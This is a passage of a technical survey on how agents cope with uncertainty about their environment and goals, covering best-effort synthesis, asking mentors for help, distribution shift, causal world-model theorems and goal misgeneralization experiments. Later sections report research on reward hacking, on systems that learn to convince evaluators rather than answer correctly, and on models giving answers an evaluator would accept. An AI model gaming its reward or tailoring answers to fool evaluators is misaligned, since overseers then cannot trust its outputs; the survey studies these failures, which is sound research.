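If no winning strategy exists, every best-effort strategy fails in at least one environment, and the definition may not determine which one. In the two-doors example, "always go left" and "always go right" are both best-effort strategies, even if the left door is safe 99% of the time. Aminof and colleagues acknowledge that dominance cannot rank two such strategies without information about which environment matters more.

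Keeping success possible is also a weak requirement. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a run in which a robot builds an arch next to a person who sometimes helps and sometimes undoes its work. At one point the robot does nothing, and the person removes a block. Doing nothing is compatible with best effort here, because the robot can still complete the arch afterwards.

Dominance also treats all failures alike. An agent that never leaves fails in both rooms, so going left dominates staying. A best-effort agent must therefore risk the pit, although a designer might prefer it to stay.

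Even so, best effort gives up no guarantee that was available. Finding a best-effort strategy takes about as much computation as running an algorithm that returns nothing when no winning strategy exists, and it rules out strategies that needlessly give up a chance of success. The agent may also reach a winning history during the run, after which it is guaranteed to achieve the goal whatever the environment does next, as long as the assumption holds. The algorithm computes which states are winning, so a monitor could tell an operator when this happens.

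This is a good reason to use best effort to filter strategies, but not to rely on whichever one the algorithm returns. A prior over the environments or a ranking of the possible outcomes can help the designer choose among the remaining strategies.

### Fallback goals

In *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025) let the designer rank outcomes in tiers, each including all the requirements of the tier below. After every history, an *adaptive strategy* guarantees the highest tier it can. Subject to that, it preserves the chance of reaching the highest tier that the environment's cooperation would allow. If the environment cooperates and a higher tier can then be guaranteed, the strategy guarantees that tier from then on.

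If the lower tier is "never fall into a pit" and the higher tier is "also get out", the agent in the two-doors example would stay where it is, because either door could lead to a pit. If it could knock, it would guarantee both tiers.

In the paper's example, a robot starts in office A of a circular building. It can always reach office D through the other offices, but the building manager may close the gates to the laboratory. The lowest tier is to clean office D, the next is to clean the laboratory as well, and the highest is to clean the laboratory before office D.

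A best-effort strategy for the lowest tier alone may stop after cleaning office D. A best-effort strategy for either higher tier may go to the laboratory first, where the manager could lock the robot in. An adaptive strategy cleans office D first and then enters the laboratory if the gates are open. This rules out the highest tier, but any attempt to reach that tier would put the lowest at risk.

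To find such a strategy, the algorithm searches every pair of tiers for actions that preserve the lower tier's guarantee whatever the environment does and make progress towards the higher tier for at least one of the environment's reactions. The number of pairs, and so the extra work, grows with the square of the number of tiers, with ten tiers forming 45 pairs.

A fallback goal can also protect against a sensor that is sometimes wrong. In *LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input*, Hagemeier, De Giacomo and Vardi (2025) require a strategy to achieve a main goal if all the readings are correct, and a backup goal no matter which of the unreliable readings are wrong. In one of their examples, a hiker wants to eat every harmless berry on a trail but may mistake poisonous berries for harmless ones. Her backup goal is to avoid being sick at the end.

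Eating only the berries that look harmless achieves the main goal if her eyes are reliable, but it may violate the backup goal. If a medicinal herb is certain to grow somewhere on the trail, she can collect it, eat all the berries, and take the medicine after the last one. If there may be no herb, no strategy achieves both goals.

An algorithm can find such a strategy by combining two automata. One treats every reading as correct and tracks the main goal. The other ignores the unreliable readings and accepts only if the backup goal holds for all their possible values. The agent has to reach a point where both accept. This problem is also 2EXPTIME-complete. The researchers built the second automaton both by projection and by the belief-state method. They also wrote both goals as a single MSO formula and had Mona build one automaton from it. This last method solved the most problems within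 30 minutes, and took at most 2.5 times as long as solving for the two goals separately.

### Asking for help

An agent can also ask someone who knows what to do. A designer who has a model of the environment can use it to determine when the agent should ask. Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Li and colleagues for systems with a human operator, such as autopilots. The method computes how an adversarial environment could make the system fail, and monitors whether the actual environment is behaving that way. It alerts the operator only when this happens, a minimum number of steps before a possible failure.

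A learning agent may have no such model. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. The agent tries to maximise the product of its probabilities of avoiding catastrophe in each round. With a risk of 0.1% per round, it has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, so the risk per round has to shrink as the number of rounds grows.

"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, any algorithm either asks a mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper also gives an algorithm whose regret and share of rounds in which it asks both approach 0 over time, provided that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in the standard online setting, where no mistake is catastrophic.

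*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has the agent act independently if the current state is close to relevant states it has already asked about, and ask a mentor otherwise. The mentor's answers are the agent's only feedback, because nobody can observe the true probability of a catastrophe. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does, so the guarantee is weak if the mentor is careless.

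In this model, the mentor's action also depends only on the state. States that require different actions must therefore look different to the agent. In the two-doors example, an agent that had asked the mentor in the first room would treat the second as familiar and walk into the pit.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests asking for help in the video game CoinRun, but gives no formal guarantee. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In 1,000 test levels, the coin's position was random, and the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. When the agent asked for help, a second agent, trained with random coin positions, chose the action for that step.

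In five of the methods, the agent asked when it was unsure what to do, for example when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. The other two used an anomaly detector, applied to either the image or the agent's internal features. All seven improved the results, but agents using the first five methods mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after they had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than those five methods and about as well as the anomaly detectors.

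To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. Both did far better than the other methods. The program given the image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers suspect that the internal features do not represent the coin. If so, no test based on them could detect that the coin had moved.

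## Distribution shift as uncertainty about the environment

A trained agent can fail in deployment because familiar environments occur in different proportions, or because it meets environments absent from training. A worst-case guarantee fully covers a change in proportions. New environments are harder, because the designer has to consider every environment that the training data did not rule out.

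### New proportions

Suppose a delivery robot succeeds with probability 0.9 on dry floors and 0.6 on wet ones. If 95% of the floors are dry, its overall success rate is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.885. If 95% are wet, the rate falls to 0.615, and no mix of dry and wet floors can bring it below 0.6.

The general proof is short. Let w(E) be the proportion of runs that take place in environment E, so that these proportions sum to 1. If P(σ, E) ≥ v for every E, then

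Σ w(E) × P(σ, E) ≥ Σ w(E) × v = v.

The designer doesn't need to know the old or new proportions, and the proportions may change every day. But each run must stay in one environment, because a strategy's scores on dry floors and on wet floors don't determine how well it does if a floor gets wet halfway through a run.

A high average in training gives no such protection. A second strategy might succeed with probability 0.95 on dry floors and 0.2 on wet ones. If 95% of floors are dry, it averages 0.9125, so a designer who looks only at the training average would prefer it to the first strategy. If 95% are wet, its average falls to 0.2375.

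A designer who knew the new proportions could often choose a better strategy for them. Bordais and Raskin proved that the worst-case value equals the lowest prior value, so knowing the proportions doesn't help when they are the least favourable ones.

Sometimes the designer knows what kinds of change are possible but not which one has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents each shift as an intervention on a causal model of the environment. The agent keeps a joint belief about the current state and the shift. As in an ordinary POMDP, the best achievable reward over a fixed number of steps is the maximum of a finite list of linear functions of this belief, so the same planning methods apply.

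### When training leaves the environment open

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the best strategy there. In a new zoo, reading the map is better only if the robot reads an unfamiliar map correctly more than 95% of the time.

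The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is fully observed. But many rules for reading maps fit a finite set of training maps, and the robot can't determine which rule is right for the new map. The otters' location is therefore hidden from it in practice.

Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP*. It starts from a prior over environments and uses the training data to compute a posterior. Each run takes place in one environment drawn from this posterior, as in a multi-environment MDP with a prior, except that there may be infinitely many environments. If the prior is correct, a strategy's expected reward in this model equals its expected reward at test time.

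The best strategy in the model may take an action that is not optimal in any single environment. Looking through the windows is one example, because in every zoo an agent that knew how to read the map would go straight to the otters. Knocking in the two-doors example also wastes a step in both rooms, but an agent that doesn't know which room it is in should still knock.

### Guessing the label of an image

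Ghosh and colleagues tested this on FashionMNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of clothing. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing on the same picture until it is right, which ends the run.

Suppose the training data give a new picture a 0.6 probability of being a shirt, 0.3 of being a coat and 0.1 of being a dress. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm treats the task as an MDP, where the best action depends only on the current state. The picture doesn't change after a wrong guess, so the agent guesses "shirt" again. If a run allows 20 guesses, the agent loses 20 points whenever the picture isn't a shirt, so it loses 8 points on average.

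An agent that eliminates wrong answers guesses "shirt", then "coat", then "dress". It loses nothing with probability 0.6, one point with probability 0.3 and two points with probability 0.1, so it loses 0.5 points on average.

An agent without memory can't rule out labels it has already tried, but it can guess at random. If it chooses each label with the probability it assigns to that label, it makes two wrong guesses on average. The best random rule chooses labels with probabilities proportional to the square roots of those probabilities, here about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and makes about 1.7 wrong guesses on average. It tries unlikely labels more often than the first rule does, because each wrong guess loses a point and an agent that rarely tries the right label makes many wrong guesses.

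In the experiment, DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to repeat its first guess. Both the process of elimination and a version that guessed at random after a first mistake did better on new pictures. All three had performed equally well on the training pictures, so the designer could not have used the training score to choose between them.

Random behaviour helps only if it reflects what the agent doesn't know. An agent should take the route it knows in a maze similar to many it has seen, and explore at random only in mazes where it is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a strategy that adds the same kind of randomness everywhere can do arbitrarily worse than the best strategy.

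### An ensemble of strategies

A designer can rarely compute the updated distribution over environments for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximated it by resampling the training levels. Their algorithm, LEEP, trains several strategies, each on levels drawn at random with replacement from the training set. If it draws 200 times from 200 levels, a sample contains about 127 different levels, so each strategy trains on a somewhat different set.

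LEEP then combines the strategies. For each action, it takes the highest probability that any strategy gives that action, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one strategy goes left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, the highest values are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, so the combined strategy goes left with probability 0.53. During training, LEEP penalises each strategy for differing from the combined one. Without this penalty, the strategies might each be good but impossible for a single strategy to imitate.

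The researchers trained four strategies on each of four games from Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored higher on the full range of levels than PPO, a standard training algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the untrained random strategy, but LEEP's did not.

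An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO in Maze but did not match LEEP. Averaging the probabilities worked less well than taking the highest. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four resampled strategies are a crude substitute for a distribution over all plausible games. Their analysis of the method covers only strategies without memory, which cannot use the process of elimination.

### Adapting during the run

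Later work focuses more on strategies that learn from what happens after deployment. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) applies the epistemic POMDP to *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. At test time, it plans with models learned from those runs. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), the agent predicts the outcome of each action and uses the prediction errors to adjust its strategy, so it needs no reward signal after deployment.

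*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument for language models that solve mathematical problems. Suppose four answers are equally likely to be right. A strategy that always gives the same answer succeeds with probability 1/4, while one that tries them in turn until it is rewarded for the right one always succeeds. If the number of possible answers doubles with each additional step of reasoning, the advantage grows exponentially. The example depends on the reward, but a model solving a new problem doesn't receive one and has to judge from its own reasoning whether an answer is wrong.

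Their training method still outperformed standard ones on several mathematics benchmarks and used up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. How often a model went back over its reasoning did not correlate strongly with its results, so the benefit seems to come from better choices about what to try next.

### Average or worst case

An agent can also plan for the worst environment consistent with its data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on a two-armed slot machine. The recorded data cover only one arm, which gives 1 point half the time. An agent that penalises uncertainty enough never tries the other arm, while one that maximises its average over plausible machines tries it briefly and then keeps to the better arm.

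A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose the unknown arm either always pays or never pays, and the agent has 100 pulls.

| Strategy | Expected reward if the unknown arm always pays | Expected reward if it never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Never try it | 50 | 50 |
| Try it once, then use the better arm | 100 | 49.5 |

A worst-case designer gives up a possible gain of 50 points to avoid losing half a point. This is too cautious unless the arm almost certainly never gives a reward. An agent that minimises its largest regret would also try the arm.

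Now suppose that a bad arm breaks the machine and the agent earns nothing. If the arm is good with probability 0.6, trying it earns 60 points on average, so a designer who maximises the average still tries it and accepts a 40% chance of earning nothing. That risk is too high if the points stand for a patient's health.

Averaging a strategy's performance over the possible environments requires a credible probability for each one. The average can also be high even if the strategy always fails in one environment, which may be the only one the deployed agent faces. A worst-case guarantee requires only a set of environments that contains the actual one. But if the designer includes every environment the data do not rule out, the set may contain one in which every untried action is disastrous, and the agent can then only repeat what the data already cover.

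Ni and colleagues also tested optimising for the average on 33 datasets of simulated robot tasks. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment and a strategy with memory that does well on average across them.

| Recorded data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage of possible situations | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

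This fits the slot machine example, in which exploring helps when the recorded behaviour is poor. NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. But the best cautious method scored higher overall than NEUBAY on every group of tasks, narrowly for walking robots (83.6 against 80.1 on one benchmark) and by a wide margin for a robot in a maze (64.9 against 28.8).

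Adding a penalty for uncertainty to NEUBAY nearly doubled its score on one dataset for a hopping robot, from 54.2 to 105.8, but a strong penalty reduced its average over 12 walking datasets from 80.1 to 57.4. An agent without memory, which saw only the current state, scored 1.3 compared with NEUBAY's 43.2 in the mazes where NEUBAY had any success, but did slightly better than NEUBAY on one group of walking tasks.

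The researchers tuned two settings for each dataset by testing the strategy in the true environment, which is common practice in this field. A designer who cannot test in the true environment should expect lower scores.

### What an agent must know to handle every shift

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows what any agent must have learned if it is robust to shifts caused by interventions. The paper models the environment as a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram that shows which variables directly affect which others, with probabilities for each effect. An intervention changes a variable from outside, for example by fixing its value. The agent learns which intervention has occurred and chooses a strategy.

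Their main theorem concerns an agent that chooses an optimal strategy after every such intervention and every random mixture of interventions. For almost all environments, an outsider can then reconstruct the causal diagram and its probabilities, for the variables that affect the reward, from the agent's choices alone.

For example, suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn will be wet and earns 1 point if it is right. With probability q, which the agent knows, an experimenter turns on the sprinkler. Otherwise the experimenter covers the lawn, which keeps it dry. If the sprinkler wets the lawn with probability 0.8, the lawn will be wet with probability 0.8q. This exceeds 0.5 when q is above 0.625, so the agent should then bet on "wet". An experimenter who sees the agent switch at this point can reconstruct the sprinkler's probability as 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8 without looking at the lawn.

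The experimenter then repeats the test with the sprinkler off. If the agent switches at about 0.833, it treats an uncovered lawn as wet with probability 0.6, perhaps because of rain. The difference of 0.2 is the causal effect of the sprinkler.

The result also holds approximately for agents that are not optimal. In the test with the sprinkler on, an agent with regret of up to 0.08 might switch anywhere between 0.575 and 0.675, so the estimate would lie between 0.74 and 0.87. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Because of this error, weak causal effects may be impossible to detect. They also prove the converse, that a good causal model is enough to find a good strategy after any such shift.

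Data from an unchanged garden show how often the sprinkler is on and the lawn is wet, but they generally don't show which affects the other. If the data and any additional assumptions don't settle which, no training method can guarantee an agent that handles all the shifts.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem about one environment and many goals. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine the probability P of each transition with an error of at most

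√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent must choose between two outcomes, such as "at most k of n attempts succeed" and "more than k succeed". If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 and n is 100, a good agent changes its choice when k is near 70.

For δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error for a transition with probability 0.5 is at most about 0.075. For a transition with probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the condition without knowing much about rare events. If its goals concern only the next step, it does not need to know the transition probabilities at all.

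The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the state and doesn't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, though for agents that act at random the proof requires δ < 1/2.

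*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement on every goal with a requirement on average regret. How much good performance then reveals depends on the test. If two options succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, an agent with a relative regret of 5% chooses the worse one less than 6% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, it may choose the worse one 65% of the time. When part of the state is hidden, different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so good performance need not reveal the underlying probabilities. It still requires the agent to remember what it needs for the predictions the tests depend on.

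Richens and colleagues trained an agent in an environment with 20 states and five actions. At every depth, the agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agent learned to pursue longer goals.

Pursuing many goals in a fixed environment requires less knowledge than handling every distribution shift. An agent in an unchanged garden can plan if it knows how likely each combination of sprinkler and lawn states is at the next step. If someone covers the lawn, the agent also has to know that the cover does not turn the sprinkler off.

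### How widely the theorems apply

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its reward. This holds for a forecaster but not for most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the result without this assumption.

Another assumption is that some shifts change which strategy is best. Otherwise, an agent could handle every shift without knowing anything about it. The robot in the row of cells can handle any change in length this way, because "move right until you observe B" is optimal for every length. A worst-case guarantee is also a weaker condition than low regret. A strategy can score at least 0.6 in every environment while ignoring the differences between them, even where a better-informed agent could score 0.95.

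*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects to the term "world model". The theorem shows that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent contains or uses one. In the garden, an outsider could also reconstruct a causal model from a table listing the right bet for each value of q. Richens and colleagues likewise say that their theorem does not show how an agent uses the information encoded in its strategy.

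The post also points out that the agent in the 2024 theorem is told which intervention has occurred, whereas a real agent has to find out through its sensors. Richens and Everitt had already argued that being told makes the task easier, so an agent that is not told needs at least the same knowledge. This is correct, but perhaps no agent can meet the theorem's condition without being told. If the experimenter keeps q secret and the agent observes nothing else, it must bet the same way whether the lawn is almost certainly covered or the sprinkler is almost certainly on. Its regret will be high in one of these cases, however accurate its model of the garden is.

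## Goal misgeneralization as uncertainty about the goal

An agent can cope with every change in its environment and still go to the wrong place, because its training rewards may fit more than one goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) first demonstrated this experimentally, using simple video games.

### Coins, cheese and keys

One of the games was CoinRun. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end tends to run past the coin when it is elsewhere. In a maze game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

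The CoinRun agent might have learned to keep moving right, or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through it in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, gave its highest predictions just in front of the wall. The critic had therefore learned a different proxy from the part that chooses the agent's actions.

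An agent can learn a proxy even if it does not match the goal perfectly. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were nearly always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

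More varied training helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for the coin. In the maze, however, the mouse still relied on location unless the cheese was moved around within quite a large area near the corner during training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish this failure from incompetence. One of their agents has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learns to do so by following a partner that knows the order. If the researchers turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck, which is a failure of capability. If the partner instead visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent keeps following it skilfully round every obstacle, despite observing the penalties, and scores far worse than an agent that moves at random.

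An agent can also cause the shift itself. In another of their games, the agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on runs of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. In runs of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps did not have this problem, because they had experienced levels without monsters.

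Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model. Its prompt contained ten examples in which the model asked for the values of an expression's two unknown variables before evaluating it. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?". The researchers acknowledge that they designed many of their cases to produce the failure, so the cases show that it can happen but not how common it is.

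### Evidence from 2026

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goals agents learn when several fit their training. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

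The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. A single score for each object predicts, in about 90% of held-out pairs, which of the two objects an agent reaches more often. Shape tended to matter more than colour. Agents also kept some of their preference for the first object's features after training on the second, even if the second object did not share them.

These tendencies depend on the set-up. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

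The evidence from language-model agents is weaker. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B could walk to a goal square in a small grid, which the model saw in full as text. In one version, it needed a key to open a door on the way, and it always succeeded. In another version, which had the key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. But it reached the goal square in 98.9% of these runs and made few non-optimal moves, so the key distracted it without replacing the goal in its prompt.

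### Levels that separate the two goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a formal account of the problem. A *level* is one configuration of the training environment, such as one maze layout, so each level is an environment in the sense used so far. The designer has a true goal, and there is also a proxy goal, which the designer need not know about. The definitions compare the two goals in a single level:

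- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every strategy that is best for the proxy goal there is also best for the true goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some strategy that is best for the proxy goal there earns less than the best possible true reward by more than C.

In their version of the cheese maze, the run ends when the mouse eats the cheese. If the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path to the cheese is also the shortest path to the corner, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse can reach both places separately, a mouse that pursues the proxy goal of reaching the corner can go there and stay, never eating the cheese.

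A level with a walled-off corner also counts as distinguishing, even though a mouse looking for the corner might eat the cheese by chance. No strategy can reach the corner, so all strategies are equally good for the proxy goal, including one that leaves the cheese alone.

The goal misgeneralizes when C-distinguishing levels are rare in training and common in deployment. Let α be their share in training and β their share in deployment, with α < β. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

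### Why a high average is not enough

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best strategy earns 0.8 in every maze. A mouse that always heads for the corner earns 0.8 when the cheese is there and 0 otherwise. If 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing (the cheese is not in the corner), the mouse's average reward is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, only 0.008 below the best. If 90% of the mazes in deployment are distinguishing, its average falls to 0.08, which is 0.72 below the best.

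The first theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalises this example. Suppose training may return any strategy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, one of these strategies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and loses more than βC of the true reward there.

The proof constructs the strategy level by level. In each C-distinguishing level, the agent follows a strategy that is best for the proxy goal but loses more than C on the true goal. In every other level, it follows any strategy that is best for the proxy goal, which by definition is also best for the true goal. The agent can combine these choices because it sees which level it is in. In training, a share α of the levels are C-distinguishing and the agent loses at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most α ≤ ε. In deployment, the share is β and the agent loses more than C in each, so its average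 loss is more than βC.

The theorem shows only that training could return such a strategy. If α is above 0, a method that found the exact maximum would not return it, because the strategy loses some reward in every distinguishing level. If α is 0, even that method could return it, because going to the corner earns full reward throughout training.

The share of distinguishing levels needed in practice varies. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, while standard training on the 2025 cheese maze, covered in the next section, needed about 10% distinguishing levels.

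### Why a small largest regret is enough

Under the second theorem, if a strategy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest possible, it loses at most ε of the average reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels.

An agent that sees the level can use the best strategy for each one, so it can have a regret of 0 in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0, and a strategy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level. Its average regret is then also at most ε, however often each level occurs.

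With ε = 0.01, this rules out the mouse that always heads for the corner, because its regret is 0.8 in a distinguishing maze. This holds whether such mazes make up 1% of the training levels or one in a million. The proxy goal also doesn't appear in the proof, so the designer doesn't need to know what the agent might pursue instead.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. If a strategy loses at most ε under every possible mix of levels, its regret must be at most ε in each level, because one such mix consists of that level alone. No weaker condition therefore protects against every shift.

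The two theorems differ partly because they use ε differently. Being within 0.01 of the smallest possible worst-case regret limits the loss in every level, whereas being within 0.01 of the best average allows a large loss in a few levels. A small enough average loss would also limit the loss in each level that occurs in training. If a level has probability q in training and the average loss is at most δ, the loss in that level is at most δ/q. For a level that occurs once in 10,000 runs, an average loss of one in a million keeps the loss in that level to at most 0.01.

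Ordinary training can hardly reach that accuracy, because it rarely samples the level. An adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret can present rare ones as often as needed, but it has to find them first. If it finds only levels whose regret is within η of the highest, the bound on the loss rises to ε + η.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires the agent to see which level it is in. Suppose the set of levels also includes the two rooms from the two-doors example, without the knock. Every strategy has a regret of at least 1/2 in one of the rooms, and an agent that tosses a coin has exactly 1/2 in both. This agent could also ignore the cheese in half of its runs through the mazes. It would lose 0.4 on average by doing so, so its largest regret would still be 1/2 and it would still count as optimal.

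Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound, ε + g, for agents that do not see the level. The term g is the lowest worst-case regret any strategy can achieve over all levels, minus the lowest average regret any strategy can achieve in deployment. In this example, g is 1/2 if deployment consists only of mazes in which the mouse sees the cheese. They suggest closing the gap with a refined criterion that also takes the other levels into account.

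The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels. Designers are least likely to have checked it in rare situations, and an adversary looking for high regret may send the agent into those situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a wrong reward *goal misspecification* and treats it as a separate problem from goal misgeneralization. It describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at giving correct answers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that such failures result from optimising a proxy reward with a capable model, not from particular training choices.

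Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for an AI system that answers questions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that is optimal for the feedback gives the answers the evaluator would accept, not the ones the system considers most likely. Low regret doesn't prevent this, because regret is measured against the evaluator's mistaken feedback.

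Finally, the guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life at a time when she always met her friends in restaurants. During a pandemic she prefers video calls, but the assistant keeps booking tables. A simulator that can vary the restaurant, the guests and the time would not reveal this problem if nobody had thought to include a pandemic.

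### When nothing available separates the goals

If every level available in training is non-distinguishing, an agent that is optimal for the proxy goal has zero regret in all of them, so minimising the largest regret does nothing to prevent goal misgeneralization.

Friedl and colleagues call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if both have the same best strategies under every training distribution. Suppose a training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, and the two goals require very different behaviour elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues prove that the method may then return an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside training, even if all the feedback was correct. An agent that is optimal for the wrong goal everywhere is also optimal for the right goal in training, so the method may return it.

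One of their examples is a system trained on an engineer's labels of whether pieces of code are correct. Even if all the training labels are right, both "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit them. The two rules give different answers only for code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

This result applies to methods that are not biased toward any of the agents that do equally well in training. Experiments by Brown and Young show that real methods are biased toward some of these agents. To rely on this bias, a designer would have to know that it favours the intended goal.

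An agent can also continue to learn in new levels where it gets no reward. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin always on the right generalised correctly after learning this way. The agent could learn from the new levels that the coin and the right-hand end are different, but not which one the designer wanted. So the learning method must have favoured the coin, or behaviour that served both goals.

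### One behaviour for several goals

A designer who cannot find out which goal the agent has learned can compute a strategy that satisfies every candidate goal. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a variant of their synthesis problem where each environment has its own goal, and one strategy must achieve whichever goal belongs to the actual environment. In their example, the two cars must still visit A and B again and again, but must now avoid extra cells. The hero in the Wumpus world only has to stay alive and reach the gold after visiting A. The search works as before, with a different goal for each tracker, and the complexity class stays the same.

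To apply this to an uncertain goal, the designer makes one copy of the maze for each candidate goal. Without a reward or correction during the run, the agent cannot tell the copies apart, so it is in the same cell in all of them. The search therefore tracks a single position in the maze and, separately, the progress toward each goal. For a maze with 100 cells and ten goals of the form "visit this cell at some point", it needs at most 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 combined states. Ten different mazes of this size could have 100¹⁰ combinations of positions alone.

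Suppose a mouse is in a corridor of seven cells, and cell 1 is the corner. In training, the cheese was always in cell 1, so "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" both fit the rewards. The run ends when the mouse eats the cheese.

| New situation | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the corner | Reaching both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse in cell 4, cheese in cell 7 | 3 steps | 3 steps | 9 steps |
| The same, but the run ends after 3 steps | 3 steps | 3 steps | impossible |
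| Mouse in cell 5, cheese in cell 3 | 2 steps | impossible | impossible |

With the cheese in cell 7 and enough time, the mouse can go three steps left to the corner and then six steps right to the cheese. It has to visit the corner first because eating the cheese ends the run. It achieves both goals without learning which one the designer meant. If a reward loses 1% of its value for each step of delay, the six extra steps reduce the cheese's value by about 6%, while a mouse that stays in the corner gets none of that value.

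If the run ends after three steps, the mouse has to go left to reach the corner and right to reach the cheese. This is the two-doors problem again, with two copies of the same room, so no strategy can guarantee success with probability greater than 1/2.

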